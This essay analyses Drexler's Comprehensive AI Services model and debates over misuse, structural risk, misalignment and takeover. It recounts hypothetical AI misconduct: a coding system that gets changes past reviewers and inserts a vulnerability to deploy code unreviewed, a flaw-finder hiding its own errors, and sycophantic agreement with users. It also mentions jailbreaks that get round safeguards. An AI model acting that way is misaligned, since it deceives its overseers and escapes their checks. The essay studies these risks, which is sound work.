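# Misuse, concentrated power and structural risk in a world of superintelligent AI services

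## AI services, and how they can do harm without goals of their own

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Most early writing on its dangers described it as an agent, a single system that can plan, improve itself and act until it reaches its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). The danger is that such an agent could have the wrong goal and pursue it very effectively.

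In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler started from the observation that AI systems are products of research and development and that they perform tasks. He argued that if this process went far enough, people could have superhuman ability at every task without ever building a system that pursues open-ended goals of its own. He called this result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, and used the term "AGI agent", after "artificial general intelligence", for the older picture of a single system with such goals.

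### Services, and the service that builds them

Drexler takes the word "service" from software engineering, where it means a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. In a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, published under the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defined a service more tightly as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Once the system has delivered the result, it has nothing further to do.

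Drexler's standard example is language translation. In a 2018 talk, given the year before the report and also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a translator as a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and outputs another. A better translator would need to know more, such as chemistry for a chemistry book, history for a history book, and a good grasp of human motives for a novel. It could conceivably know more about the world than any person does, and its whole task would still be to translate the text it was given.

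A bounded AI service can still plan and act in the world. A self-driving car does both, and Drexler calls it an agent, but it counts as a service because its task is to get somebody to an address. He concedes in the 2019 report that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe AGI agents. They differ in how far their goals reach, which is a matter of degree.

In Drexler's account, a collection of specialised AI services can fill its own gaps because one of those services is building new ones. When a client wants something that no existing system can do, development services work out what the client is asking for, suggest designs, train a new system or combine existing ones, test the result, and then monitor and upgrade it in use. Each step is a bounded task that a separate system can perform. No system has to rewrite itself, since building a translator, for example, doesn't change the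 system that builds it. The collection can therefore come to perform any task, although no single system in it can perform them all. This is why Drexler says that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) plays the role of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The same reasoning applies to AI research. If AI can automate human tasks bit by bit, it can also automate the work of AI researchers, and each improvement will speed up the next. Drexler accepts that this could produce an "intelligence explosion", the runaway feedback that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. He thinks it would happen across AI technology as a whole, rather than inside one self-improving machine as others had proposed.

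Drexler argues that such services would tend not to seek power. He is replying to Bostrom, who had argued that a wide range of goals give an agent reason to preserve itself, gather resources and become more intelligent, because all of these help it later. Drexler accepts this for goals that stretch indefinitely into the future. But he argues that these pursuits would be a waste for a system that only has to finish a task on time and within budget, and that developers who train for efficiency will tend to train them away.

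If AI services have no goals of their own, as Drexler argues, they serve the goals of whoever directs them. A translation service will translate a ransom note as readily as a poem. Drexler acknowledges that the resources of AI services are neutral in their applications. He expects human organisations that use these services to pursue things the services themselves have no reason to pursue, including resources and self-preservation. When asked at the 2018 talk whether the technology giants could be trusted to get alignment right, he answered that he worried less about whether organisations would make aligned AI than about whether the organisations were themselves aligned with general goals. Years later, in the essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he still held that the crucial question is what people should do with AI, not what AI will do with them.

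How much danger remains when a superintelligent AI has no goals depends partly on what counts as a danger. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety for many years, objected in the discussion beneath Shah's summary that Drexler had framed the human side of the problem too narrowly. Drexler's question of what humans might choose to do with their capabilities is about misuse. Dai preferred to ask how to design humans and AI together to minimize the total risk, because AI can make human failings worse even when nobody has chosen to do harm. His objection is fair, and it means harms need to be divided more finely than into those caused by bad machines and those caused by bad people.

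### Four kinds of harm from one service

When Drexler's report came out, people who worked on AI policy mostly divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division covers only the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. They also proposed a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the situation in which people compete and make decisions.

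Six years later, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind team that included Dafoe, split accidents into misalignment and mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They group risks by remedy, and so by which party, if any, has bad intent. They do not claim that the four areas cover every risk or never overlap.

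A program that finds flaws in software can illustrate all four. Drexler lists both computer hacking and computer security among the services he expects, and such a program would be useful for either. When a client gives it some code, it reads the code and returns a list of the places where an attacker could break in. Its task ends with that list, just as a translator's ends with the translation.

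Suppose first that the list is wrong. The service flags a harmless line in a hospital's record system as dangerous, and the engineers rush out a repair that brings the system down. This is a *mistake* as Shah and colleagues define it: a short run of outputs directly causes harm, and the AI system did not know that it would. They expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most such cases: testing, staged release, and automatic checks on an action before it takes effect. They think severe harm from a mistake alone is unlikely, with two exceptions. Military competition could push people to deploy a system despite the stakes, and an AI system doing research could invent something destructive without recognising the danger.

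Now suppose that the list is right but a thief asked for it. The thief runs the service on a bank's payment software and uses the list to steal money. This is *misuse*, and the service has no error to correct, because the same list would have let the bank repair its software. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer. That last condition makes sense for a company deciding whom to keep away from its models, but it excludes a government or company that builds its own flaw-finder to rob others, since the user is then also the developer. In a world of services these could be the most dangerous users, so the services model needs a wider definition, in which misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system that works as they direct, whoever built it.

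*Misalignment* occurs when the system itself works against the people it is supposed to serve, pursuing something that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system whose developers reward it for each change to a program that goes into use. It learns to get changes through, whether or not the code is good, and takes shortcuts where the human reviewers are unlikely to look. Later, when the developers trust it more and check it less, it inserts a vulnerability that allows it to deploy code without any review. Similarly, a flaw-finder rewarded for every repair that a client accepted might learn not to report new flaws that its own repairs had introduced.

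This differs from a mistake in that the system knows why its output is bad. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly. A system knows the reason if it lies somewhere in the system or its training, so that researchers could in principle find it there, even when the system cannot put it into words. An AI system that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, because the missing fact was outside the system. A flaw-finder that skips whatever its reviewers tend to overlook has not made a mistake in this sense, because the reason lies in the system or its training.

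Deception alone does not show which kind of harm has occurred. For example, a vendor could build its flaw-finder to leave certain flaws off the list so that the vendor can exploit them later. This deceives the clients, but the service does exactly what its developer wants. It is misuse in the wider sense, and research into making AI systems follow their developers' intentions would not prevent it.

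Drexler's bounds would not entirely rule out real misalignment. The coding system in the example has a goal that outlasts any one task, which is the sort of goal he expects services to lack. But Shah and colleagues also describe misalignment with a short horizon. In one experiment they cite, a language model commented on an argument after the user said whether they liked it, and the model's verdict agreed with the user 80% of the time. Commenting on an argument is about as bounded a task as translating one, so a service can flatter its client without any long-term plan. The bounds are still valuable because they make such failures easier to notice and fix.

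In the fourth case, two rival states each run a flaw-finder on their own networks and on the other's, and each knows the other is doing so. This can lead to harm without any theft or faulty system. A flaw is useful to an attacker only until the defender repairs it, so an attacker who waits may lose the chance to use it. The surest way to learn what a rival is preparing is to get inside its network, which looks to the rival like the start of an attack. In a crisis, both sides therefore have a reason to strike early, even if both would prefer that neither struck at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe refer to this pressure as the "cybersecurity dilemma" and note a widespread worry that AI will make it worse by strengthening attack more than defence.

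Harm of this sort is a *structural risk*: it comes from how AI changes incentives and relations among actors, without anyone intending it and without any system failing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a useful test. Change the behaviour of one person or one organisation, and see whether the risk falls. Stopping the thief protects the bank. Replacing one state's general with a calmer one does little, because the next general will face the same choice. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once, and on one reading of events this helped to bring on a war that many of them saw as defensive. The trains ran as their designers had intended. (Historians still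 argue about how much the railways mattered.)

Structural pressures can also cause harms that look like technical failures. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when their unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

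The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead uses three categories, misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which puts mistakes and misalignment back together. Its evidence of harm that has already happened includes fraud with AI-generated content, a clear case of misuse. For the services model, though, it is useful to keep mistakes and misalignment apart, because Drexler's argument bears mainly on misalignment. If he is right, the misaligned agent is less of a worry, but the risks from the thief and the two states are unchanged. The risk from the states is the harder one for a developer to address. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their safety plan because these often require new norms or institutions, which a company cannot supply by changing its models.

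### How far the model fits AI in December 2026

The leading AI systems of December 2026 only partly fit Drexler's model. A few companies sell them as services, and much of what customers buy is bounded work. But the same general model translates, writes code and answers legal questions, and also works as an agent that plans and acts over long periods. Shah expected something like this in 2019, when he doubted that separate services would outperform a single general agent once people could build one. The 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues traces the trend from the chess computer Deep Blue, which did one thing, to language models that take on new tasks without special training. Drexler thinks the same period supports his model, because he sees the best results coming from systems with many components and considers what the industry calls "agentic" mostly a way of organising work on particular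 tasks.

Both have a point, and current products don't settle which is right. CAIS is best treated as a limiting case in which every task is bounded and no system has lasting goals of its own. Real systems are close to that limit in some uses and far from it in others. The limiting case is useful for thinking about harm because it rules out the AI's own goals as a cause. If a danger remains when the AI has no goals at all, aligning the AI's goals will not remove it.

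## Drexler's position: the danger moves to people, and services can help contain it

Drexler agrees that much of the danger would remain. In the preface to the 2019 report, he writes that problems about what advanced AI systems might choose to do look "relatively tractable", which shifts attention to what humans might choose to do with their capabilities. He adds that advanced AI could be pivotal in solving the problems it creates. On this view, the main danger comes from the people who direct AI services, and other AI services provide much of the protection against them.

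In the 2018 talk, Drexler illustrated this with a deliberately hard case, a military command that has superintelligent services for planning and fighting. He thinks commanders would not want a system to guess at their wishes, so the planning services would offer them options. The commanders would state how much harm to civilians they would accept for a given effect on enemy forces and on international opinion, and the services would find excellent plans within those terms. Even though the AI works perfectly in this case, whether it produces a defensible campaign or an atrocity depends on the terms the commanders set.

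Drexler also thinks the services model makes ordinary AI risks more urgent. Automated research speeds up the development of every capability, including harmful ones, so he expects failures, abuse and economic disruption to arrive sooner than people anticipate, and perhaps in more acute forms. The risks he lists include criminal use and destabilising military applications.

### The risks Drexler grants

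One section of the 2019 report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". One risk is that somebody will order an AGI agent. Services that can build any AI system can build one with open-ended goals, and Drexler accepts that such an agent could threaten human existence if nobody directed or constrained it properly. He doubts that clients would have much reason to want one, since services could already do anything useful that the agent could do. But he considers systems that pursue open-ended goals in the world, such as making as much money as possible, a particularly difficult problem. Someone who wants money and does not care how the system gets it would have a reason to order one.

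Drexler also warns that connected services, each with only a bounded task, might together start to act like an agent without anyone ordering it. For example, a company might link services that set prices, buy advertising and decide which products to develop, and adjust all three according to revenue. The linked system could then pursue revenue in ways that nobody at the company had asked for or noticed. Drexler doesn't estimate how likely this is. He recommends studying both how to design stable systems of services and how agents behave.

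Other harms on Drexler's list involve neither a rogue agent nor a criminal. A service that helps one person can threaten another's business, job or privacy, or a country's military security. Drexler notes that those who cause such disruption and those who suffer it may both have legitimate interests, which makes the remedy a matter of politics and law. When a firm automates its bookkeeping and dismisses the bookkeepers, there is no attack for security services, his term for AI services that detect and block physical threats, to stop.

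Services can also harm the people who ask for them. AI systems already make games more addictive and tune messages for appeal without regard to truth, and Drexler sees enormous scope for more advanced ones to "please the people they harm". He compares this to food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. A bad actor could build such a service on purpose, but ordinary competition for customers could also produce it. This is awkward for the services model, which relies heavily on clients to say what they want and judge whether they got it. Drexler concedes that even effective human oversight would not be enough, and calls the questions of value and policy potentially intractable.

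Drexler's passage on bad actors is the shortest in the section, at three sentences in a report of nearly two hundred pages. He says that people can already use AI to do intentional harm and that better services could give them more power, in expected and unexpected ways. Services could also help to detect bad actors and defend against them, he says, and he calls for the study of new policies. He does not describe who the bad actors might be or work through an example of an attack.

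The report's history partly explains this. Drexler assembled it from documents he had shared between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, and many of those discussions were about AGI agents. Readers therefore have to piece together his fuller answer to misuse from sections on other topics, mostly on how a world with superintelligent services could protect itself from superintelligent agents. Much, but not all, of that answer also applies to human attackers.

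### Unsafe development as a bad-actor risk

Drexler uses "bad actor" more widely than most people would, to include anyone who builds unsafe AI when safe methods exist, even if they mean no harm. His reasoning is clearest in his discussion of medical research. Other researchers had worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that the job doesn't have to go to a single agent. Separate services could model biological systems, run experiments and compare proposals, while physicians, regulators and citizens' groups kept their present roles. If this works about as well as the single agent would, a laboratory gives up very little by choosing it. He concludes that if safety need not greatly slow development, "unsafe development is best viewed as a bad-actor risk".

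He later applies the term to all systems that are radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes. A laboratory that recklessly builds an AGI agent therefore belongs in the same class as a gang that uses a bounded service to rob a bank. This makes much of the old problem of misalignment a problem of human conduct. If safe methods are available and cheap, researchers have less need to invent others, but somebody has to stop the people who refuse to use them.

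This argument depends on safe methods being competitive with unsafe ones. If the safe method took a year longer and a competitor was six months behind, many ordinary companies would be tempted to skip it, and calling them bad actors would not explain why there were so many of them. The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake were under this kind of pressure. Drexler has two reasons to think that safe methods will usually put developers at little disadvantage. Basic AI research, such as the search for better training methods, can run quickly with little human guidance because it doesn't act on the outside world. Applications do need guidance, but providing it is part of making a product that people want.

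Both reasons apply well to a translator or a medical service, but they are weaker where customers pay for speed. Drexler accepts that competition in trading and combat will push people to let machines act without waiting for approval, although he expects leaders to keep the larger strategic decisions. So the classification is plausible for much of the economy, but it is weakest in some of the areas where an unsafe system could do the most damage.

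### Supercapabilities without superpowers

Drexler's defence against bad actors begins with the distinction between being superintelligent and having what Bostrom called "cognitive superpowers". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described six that an advanced AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and economic production. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world, so a superintelligent system would not necessarily have all six.

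Two actors cannot have the same superpower at the same time, because if one state's hacking ability exceeds everyone else's combined, no rival's can do the same. Drexler proposes the word "supercapability" for an ability that is merely enormous by present standards, which any number of actors can have.

Suppose, to simplify, that hacking ability could be measured on a single scale where the best state today scores 1, and that ten states had each reached 1,000. All ten would have a supercapability, but none would have a superpower, because each would face nine rivals with a combined score of 9,000. If one state then rose to 20,000 while the others stayed at 1,000, it would have a superpower, with more than twice its rivals' combined score. Its ability would have grown twentyfold, but it would be dangerous in Bostrom's sense because the others had not kept up.

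Drexler grants that this could happen. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, whoever is ahead could pull further ahead and gain what he and Bostrom call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to shape what happens to everyone else. Elsewhere in the report, he says that fast-improving proprietary tools could concentrate strong capabilities in one leading group. He claims only that this outcome depends on the path development takes and does not follow from superintelligence itself. He thinks it also depends partly on what people choose.

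Drexler expects any one AI system to exist among others of similar ability, and the world's total AI capacity to far exceed that of any single system. He has some reason to, since AI research was spread across many companies and universities when he wrote, and a trained system is software that people can copy and adapt for many purposes. He acknowledges that this abundance would also let people build abhorrent systems, but others could build systems to watch and oppose them.

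The distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers is sound and corrects a mistake in reasoning about superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about misuse than it may seem. Combined strength protects people only if those who hold it cooperate, and states that distrust one another may not. An attacker also doesn't need a superpower to do great harm. A group with no hope of ruling the world could still use a supercapability to disable a country's hospitals. Even if other groups had the same supercapability, that would not by itself protect the patients.

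### Defences that are ready before the attack

Somebody would have to build the defences that provide this protection. Drexler gives a four-part sketch of them in a section titled "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability". The section is mainly about AI agents that do not share human values, but he says the defences should provide physical security "regardless of the preferences of unaligned or hostile actors", which covers people too.

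Drexler's proposal begins with a design contest in which a red team of superintelligent services looks for ways to attack and a blue team looks for ways to stop them. He suggests running the contest in physical simulations biased in the attackers' favour, for example by assuming that their technology works better than anyone expects. The defenders can have as large an advantage in quantity as they need. The aim is to find out what it takes to block every attack with an ample margin. To be thorough, the teams would have to design nearly everything that technology could ever make possible before an attacker built it. That is a great deal to ask, even of superintelligent services, and Drexler says only that a good working approximation would be needed.

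The second part is to deploy the winning defences early and with more equipment and computing power than they should need. This is a case of what Bostrom calls differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A civilisation with superintelligent services could produce vastly more than ours does, and Drexler expects it to put a great deal of that into security, for the same reasons an agent with long-term goals would. He also says that defenders could have arbitrarily large advantages in intelligence gathering, planning and equipment, and in acting early to prevent a threat.

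Third, continuous surveillance must provide enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the physical harm that an untrusted actor could do, but it need not reveal what the actor intends. For example, if surveillance shows that a group's workshops could make at most 500 armed drones, a security service can keep several thousand interceptors within reach and leave the group alone. The estimated limit must not be far too high either, or the service would have to treat ordinary factories, such as those that make toys, as weapons plants.

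The last part is the physical means to stop an attack. Drexler admits that crude security might require harsh interventions or tight limits on the resources people could own. He thinks better designs could use milder measures, chosen to be as acceptable as possible in each situation while still being effective overall.

Counting what an opponent could build makes most sense for weapons that need factories and materials. Drexler addresses hacking separately and briefly, pointing out that some practical operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security, guarantees he calls unhackable. Such proofs are useful, and AI could make them far more common. But a proof covers only the software and properties it describes, so it would not stop a thief who persuades a bank employee to approve a payment.

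An obvious worry is that the defence would itself be made of superintelligent AI. Drexler replies that its designers would not need a trustworthy AGI agent to run it. They could have different systems propose policies and criticise one another's proposals, and he argues that secret cooperation among such systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. If he is right, this deals with treachery by the AI, but not by the people who instruct the security services.

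### Why defence might ease the rivalry between states

Drexler hopes these services could do more than stop criminals. States now protect themselves largely with weapons they could also use to attack, so the suspicion between the two states with flaw-finders extends to ordinary arms. When a state buys missiles to deter an invasion, its neighbour becomes alarmed and buys more of its own. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and Drexler treats it as one of today's leading strategic problems.

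Drexler imagines superintelligent services that provide "impartial, genuinely defensive security services". A system that can only stop missiles makes its owner safer at no loss to its neighbour. Impartiality is just as important, because a state with missiles and a perfect shield could attack without fear of retaliation. Its neighbours would have good reason to fear the shield, but less reason if it protected them too.

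This could work, and it would be a great improvement on deterrence by threat of destruction. But Drexler explicitly sets aside the hardest part, the "thorny, path-dependent questions" about what people perceive, want and do, and describes only a state of the world that one can envision. He lists other questions he leaves open: how the services would enforce security, what constitutional order they would entrench, how different systems of law would coexist, and how powerful, cautious actors could come to see building such a world as in their interest. He describes the result as a sketch of an objective and a process rather than a map of the road.

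This simplification is reasonable for Drexler's original purpose. If the threat is a future AI agent with strange goals, one can ask whether humanity could physically defend itself before considering the politics. With human bad actors, politics is a large part of the threat, because some of the people who might misuse superintelligent services would also pay for the security services, design them and decide whom they watch. A defence that is impartial in principle would have to stay impartial under their control, and Drexler doesn't say what would keep it so.

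One of the section's premises is "unopposed preparation", meaning that defenders can get ready before anyone is strong enough to stop them. Drexler can assume this for AGI agents because he expects powerful services to exist before powerful agents do. But human rivals already exist, and they would get services at about the same time as the defenders. They could spy on the preparations, copy them or resist them.

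### The risks of trying to take over the world

Drexler has another argument, made most vividly in the 2018 talk, that does not depend on new defences. He said that anyone who thinks an AI system might take over the world should remember that this would include overthrowing the government of China. The system would presumably have to succeed the first time, because a credible attempt that failed would bring retaliation, and it would have to do so without knowing what surveillance or AI China had. Drexler concluded that an intelligent system would not recommend a plan so risky and unlikely to succeed.

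In the 2019 report, Drexler raises the same point against some writers' hope that an AGI agent with good values would take control and run the world well. He argues that even such an agent would find it difficult to take over, openly or by stealth, "without provoking effective, preemptive opposition from powerful actors".

This is a deterrence argument, and it should apply to human rulers as well as to AI. A government that used good planning services to work out how to conquer the world would learn that it would probably lose. But when an audience member asked whether a state could take over the world using services alone, Drexler answered "Maybe so", adding that it would obviously be very risky when other states had comparable technology. The deterrence argument depends mostly on that condition. If one state is far enough ahead, its opponents may be unable to retaliate, and it might learn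 this from its own services.

The argument also assumes that leaders would rather keep what they have than gamble it. Leaders do not always think this way, and they may ignore good advice. Drexler said in the talk that human decision makers were likely to gain a broad strategic understanding before AI systems did, and would know how to get away with things while intelligence agencies were watching. He meant this as a reason to worry more about people than about AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that a careful human conspiracy would always provoke opposition in time.

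Deterrence is least effective against people who don't want to rule the world. Just after the remark about China, Drexler said that world takeover was not his dominant concern. He was more worried about an explosive growth of capabilities that could serve many purposes, including those of bad actors, and said of this, "that's what scares me". Asked about the greatest AI threat to society over the next ten or twenty years, he answered instability. He described AI propaganda pushing elections in wild directions, and an arms race tipping into war, possibly nuclear war. He also imagined somebody releasing a skilled hacking system that crippled the world's computers, whether or not its makers intended that.

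### What the later essays add and leave out

Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, after large language models had arrived. He thought they had made the risks of the services model more concrete and urgent. He still saw little value in AGI agents but now thought people would probably build them anyway. He expected the dominant threat to come from misaligned humans, whether irresponsible, power-hungry or malicious. The review skipped a long run of the original sections, which he considered either outside its focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise. These included the sections on superpowers and on security services, so he stated the main threat more firmly than before but did not update the main defence against it.

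Drexler has since returned to security in essays on his site *AI Prospects*. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he gives the deterrence argument a broader basis. Experts disagree about what current AI can do, and some research is secret. He argues that such uncertainty is inherent and will persist, so no state can be confident of winning a race for dominance. He thinks this should push states towards cooperation.

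Uncertainty can also work against cooperation, because a government that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is may decide to hurry. Drexler does not think cooperation will come automatically. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together twenty-seven of his essays, he says that states would also need confidence that defences will work and some way to verify that others are not preparing to strike. For verification, he relies on what he calls structured transparency, arrangements that reveal specific information about threats while keeping other secrets. With both in place, he thinks, states could rapidly deploy defensive systems on a scale that would "make offense pointless".

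Much of this position rests on a hopeful premise from a 2018 companion talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which is that people would have far less reason to risk everything by fighting over their shares if humanity had a thousand times its present resources.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* also begins to answer one of the questions Drexler left open in 2019: how powerful actors might come to want a defensive world. He does not expect governments to agree to it now. He proposes that analysts and planners work out the options in advance, without needing their leaders' approval, so that a plan is ready when a crisis discredits the existing policy. States could go on competing in the meantime. He thinks military strength could help if a state used it to press a rival to recognise a shared interest rather than to extract concessions. The 2019 report had no such theory of how political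 change happens. The theory requires the crisis to come early enough, and to be mild enough, for someone to carry out the plan.

Drexler gives misuse little attention in that essay. He lists it in a footnote among other real risks, including deceptive AI, and describes them all as engineering and governance problems that do not follow inevitably from greater capability. This is true of misuse in that a powerful tool doesn't force anyone to commit a crime, but it is little help in estimating how often people will choose to commit one.

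Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader who has followed Drexler's writing for more than a decade, notes similar gaps. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, he lists several important questions about which Drexler says little. When would people want agents even if they had powerful AI that was not an agent? Which of the changes Drexler describes will come first? How might a world with such capabilities go badly wrong, at what points could it go either way, and what could anyone do at those points? What technical or policy work would be especially valuable? Cotton-Barratt also asks what to make of the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can afford to build, and how much economic concentration to expect. He adds that Drexler sometimes touches on several of these questions, but that they are not his central focus.

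Cotton-Barratt says Drexler is trying to show readers what people could build, a step that comes before predicting what they will build or recommending what they should. He calls the political side of the work "strategic judo" because Drexler wants to change the situation so that powerful actors, following their own interests, will push towards good outcomes. This is a fair description, and it explains why Drexler writes at length about a secure world but says little about who might prevent it.

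In the discussion beneath *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a critic pointed to a comparison of thirty-year forecasts that seven futurists made in 1995, in which Drexler came last. He had predicted, among other things, uploaded minds and complete molecular assemblers (machines that build things atom by atom) by 2026. Cotton-Barratt replied that he reads Drexler for the shape of possible technologies, not for their dates. That reply is good enough for most of Drexler's work, but security services protect people only if they are working before the attacks they are meant to stop, so a mistake about timing could make Drexler's plan fail.

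Economic concentration matters because Drexler's distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers is reassuring only when several actors have comparable services, and his deterrence argument depends on the same condition. If only a few companies or states can afford the best AI, each has fewer rivals to keep it in check, and less has to go wrong before one of them has no capable rivals left.

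## The objection that services replace misalignment with misuse

If the main danger comes from the people who direct AI services, as Drexler thinks, it is fair to ask how much the world gains from AI systems that have no goals of their own. The world might avoid a rogue superintelligence and still fall to a dictator who controls obedient AI systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) develop this worry at length in *Misalignment or misuse*, though for AGI agents rather than services. They argue that a superhuman agent would threaten catastrophe whether it escaped its controllers or obeyed them.

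### Takeover by AI, or with AI

Their argument rests on four premises:

1. An AGI far more capable than people could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with goals that its designers did not intend would have good reason to seize them.
3. An AGI that shared its controllers' goals would put the same abilities at their disposal, including for ruling everyone else.
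4. Probably no human being is fit to hold that much power.

The second premise is the Bostrom argument that Drexler rejects for bounded services. The third comes largely from another philosopher, Simon Friederich, and anyone who accepts the first will find it hard to reject. If a misaligned AGI could defeat all of humanity, the owners of an aligned one presumably could too. A tyrant also could not count on a misaligned AGI to carry out a plan of many steps. Improving alignment might therefore make a takeover by AI less likely but a takeover by people more likely.

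Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this dilemma is inescapable. They consider the objection that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power does, and that specialised means may serve it better than either. They cite Drexler only for this point. They reply that people know water matters most for staying alive, yet still look after their health in other ways. An AGI could likewise both use specialised means and seek power. They add that a goal such as maximising pleasure has no limit in space or time, so more power would always help. This is a good reply for an agent with an open-ended goal, but it hardly applies to a bounded service.

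Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see possible exceptions to the claim that obedience leads to misuse. An AGI could be aligned with the goals of everyone who matters morally, leaving nobody outside the group for it to harm. Or its goals might match its controllers' current goals but stay the same when theirs change. That would disrupt a long conspiracy, although the AGI could then gradually become misaligned. Alignment also comes in degrees, and some degree might prevent a takeover without giving anyone enough control for catastrophic misuse. They conclude that the risks of misalignment and misuse probably trade off in practice, to an extent that depends on the methods developers use.

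The risk from misaligned AI is also unresolved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether existing lines of research will be enough as systems become more capable. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback used to train them.

### Alignment methods in the wrong hands

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry most about methods that give people fine control over how an AI behaves. One family of these methods is learning from feedback. In the standard version, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback instead. Companies use both to make their models helpful, honest and harmless.

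An AI service that is helpful and honest is also useful to criminals. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users have repeatedly found prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) concedes that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Another method is representation engineering, in which researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to, say, honesty, and then strengthen it or, just as easily, weaken it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also worry about corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system after they have built it. Safety researchers value corrigibility because it allows them to fix a bad goal, but it would also allow someone who stole the system to replace a good goal with a bad one.

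How much each method increases misuse depends on who can use it. Anyone who can type to a model can try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. Retraining requires deeper access, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal workings. Developers have that access, but outsiders can get it only by stealing the model or from an open-weight release. Developers, and any government that can coerce them, are therefore best placed to misuse a model.

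Alignment methods can also prevent misuse. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could exploit these methods, still opposes halting alignment research, partly because models without safeguards would be easier for criminals and terrorists to use. Whether alignment raises or lowers misuse depends heavily on whether "alignment" means only obeying the user or also refusing harmful requests.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't want to abandon alignment. They favour research on robustness, which is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to subvert it, and on AI control, which is meant to keep even an untrustworthy system from doing damage. They suggest that an AI's tendency to protect its own goals, usually considered a danger, might make it harder to misuse. They also propose a research programme called worst-case AI safety, which would look for ways to prevent a takeover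 without giving anyone fine control over the AI. They think safety tests should cover misuse by developers and thieves as well as customers.

They put most weight on governance, because many governance measures would reduce both risks at once. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, independent risk assessments before release, legal liability for harm, and identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power. This emphasis seems right, because robustness and control can keep an AI system doing what its developers want but give little protection when the developers themselves misuse it.

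### What carries over to services

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't discuss AI services by that name. They assume that AGI will pursue goals, and they expect strong incentives to build agents rather than tools. But part of their argument applies directly to services. A superhuman agent with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, because it would be better at resisting than people would be at misusing it. A system with little agency cannot resist on its own. They infer that lowering an AI's agency reduces the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse. If they are right, Drexler's proposal would exchange one risk for the other.

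The same paper is more encouraging elsewhere. Among the ways to reduce misalignment without adding to misuse, it lists research into suitable limits for closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight as opposed to maximising pleasure for all time. A service's task is about as closed-ended as a goal can be. But the limit applies to the AI and not to the client, so a thief who wants to rob ten banks can run the flaw-finder ten times and keep each run within the limit.

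Losing an AI that resists misuse also matters only if someone would otherwise have built one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that customers would want an assistant that refuses to do as they ask, and a dictator certainly wouldn't want one. Services are no more obedient than an agent that a dictator had aligned to himself. They are much more obedient than an agent that obeyed nobody, but few people would choose such an agent as protection against dictators.

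For systems less capable than AGI, the comparison may even favour services. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think agency makes misuse of such systems more severe, because an agent can keep pursuing a dangerous objective after the user has started it. A thief with a flaw-finding service would still have to break in, move the money and avoid the police, all of which an agent might do for them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity (2026)* treats what a person can do with AI as a function of what the person could do alone, what the AI can do, and what outside tools and access the two have between them. Bounded services leave more of the work to the person, so an incompetent criminal should gain less from them than from an equally capable AI agent. Comprehensive services would narrow this gap, since they would include planning services that could tell the criminal which other services to use and in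 what order.

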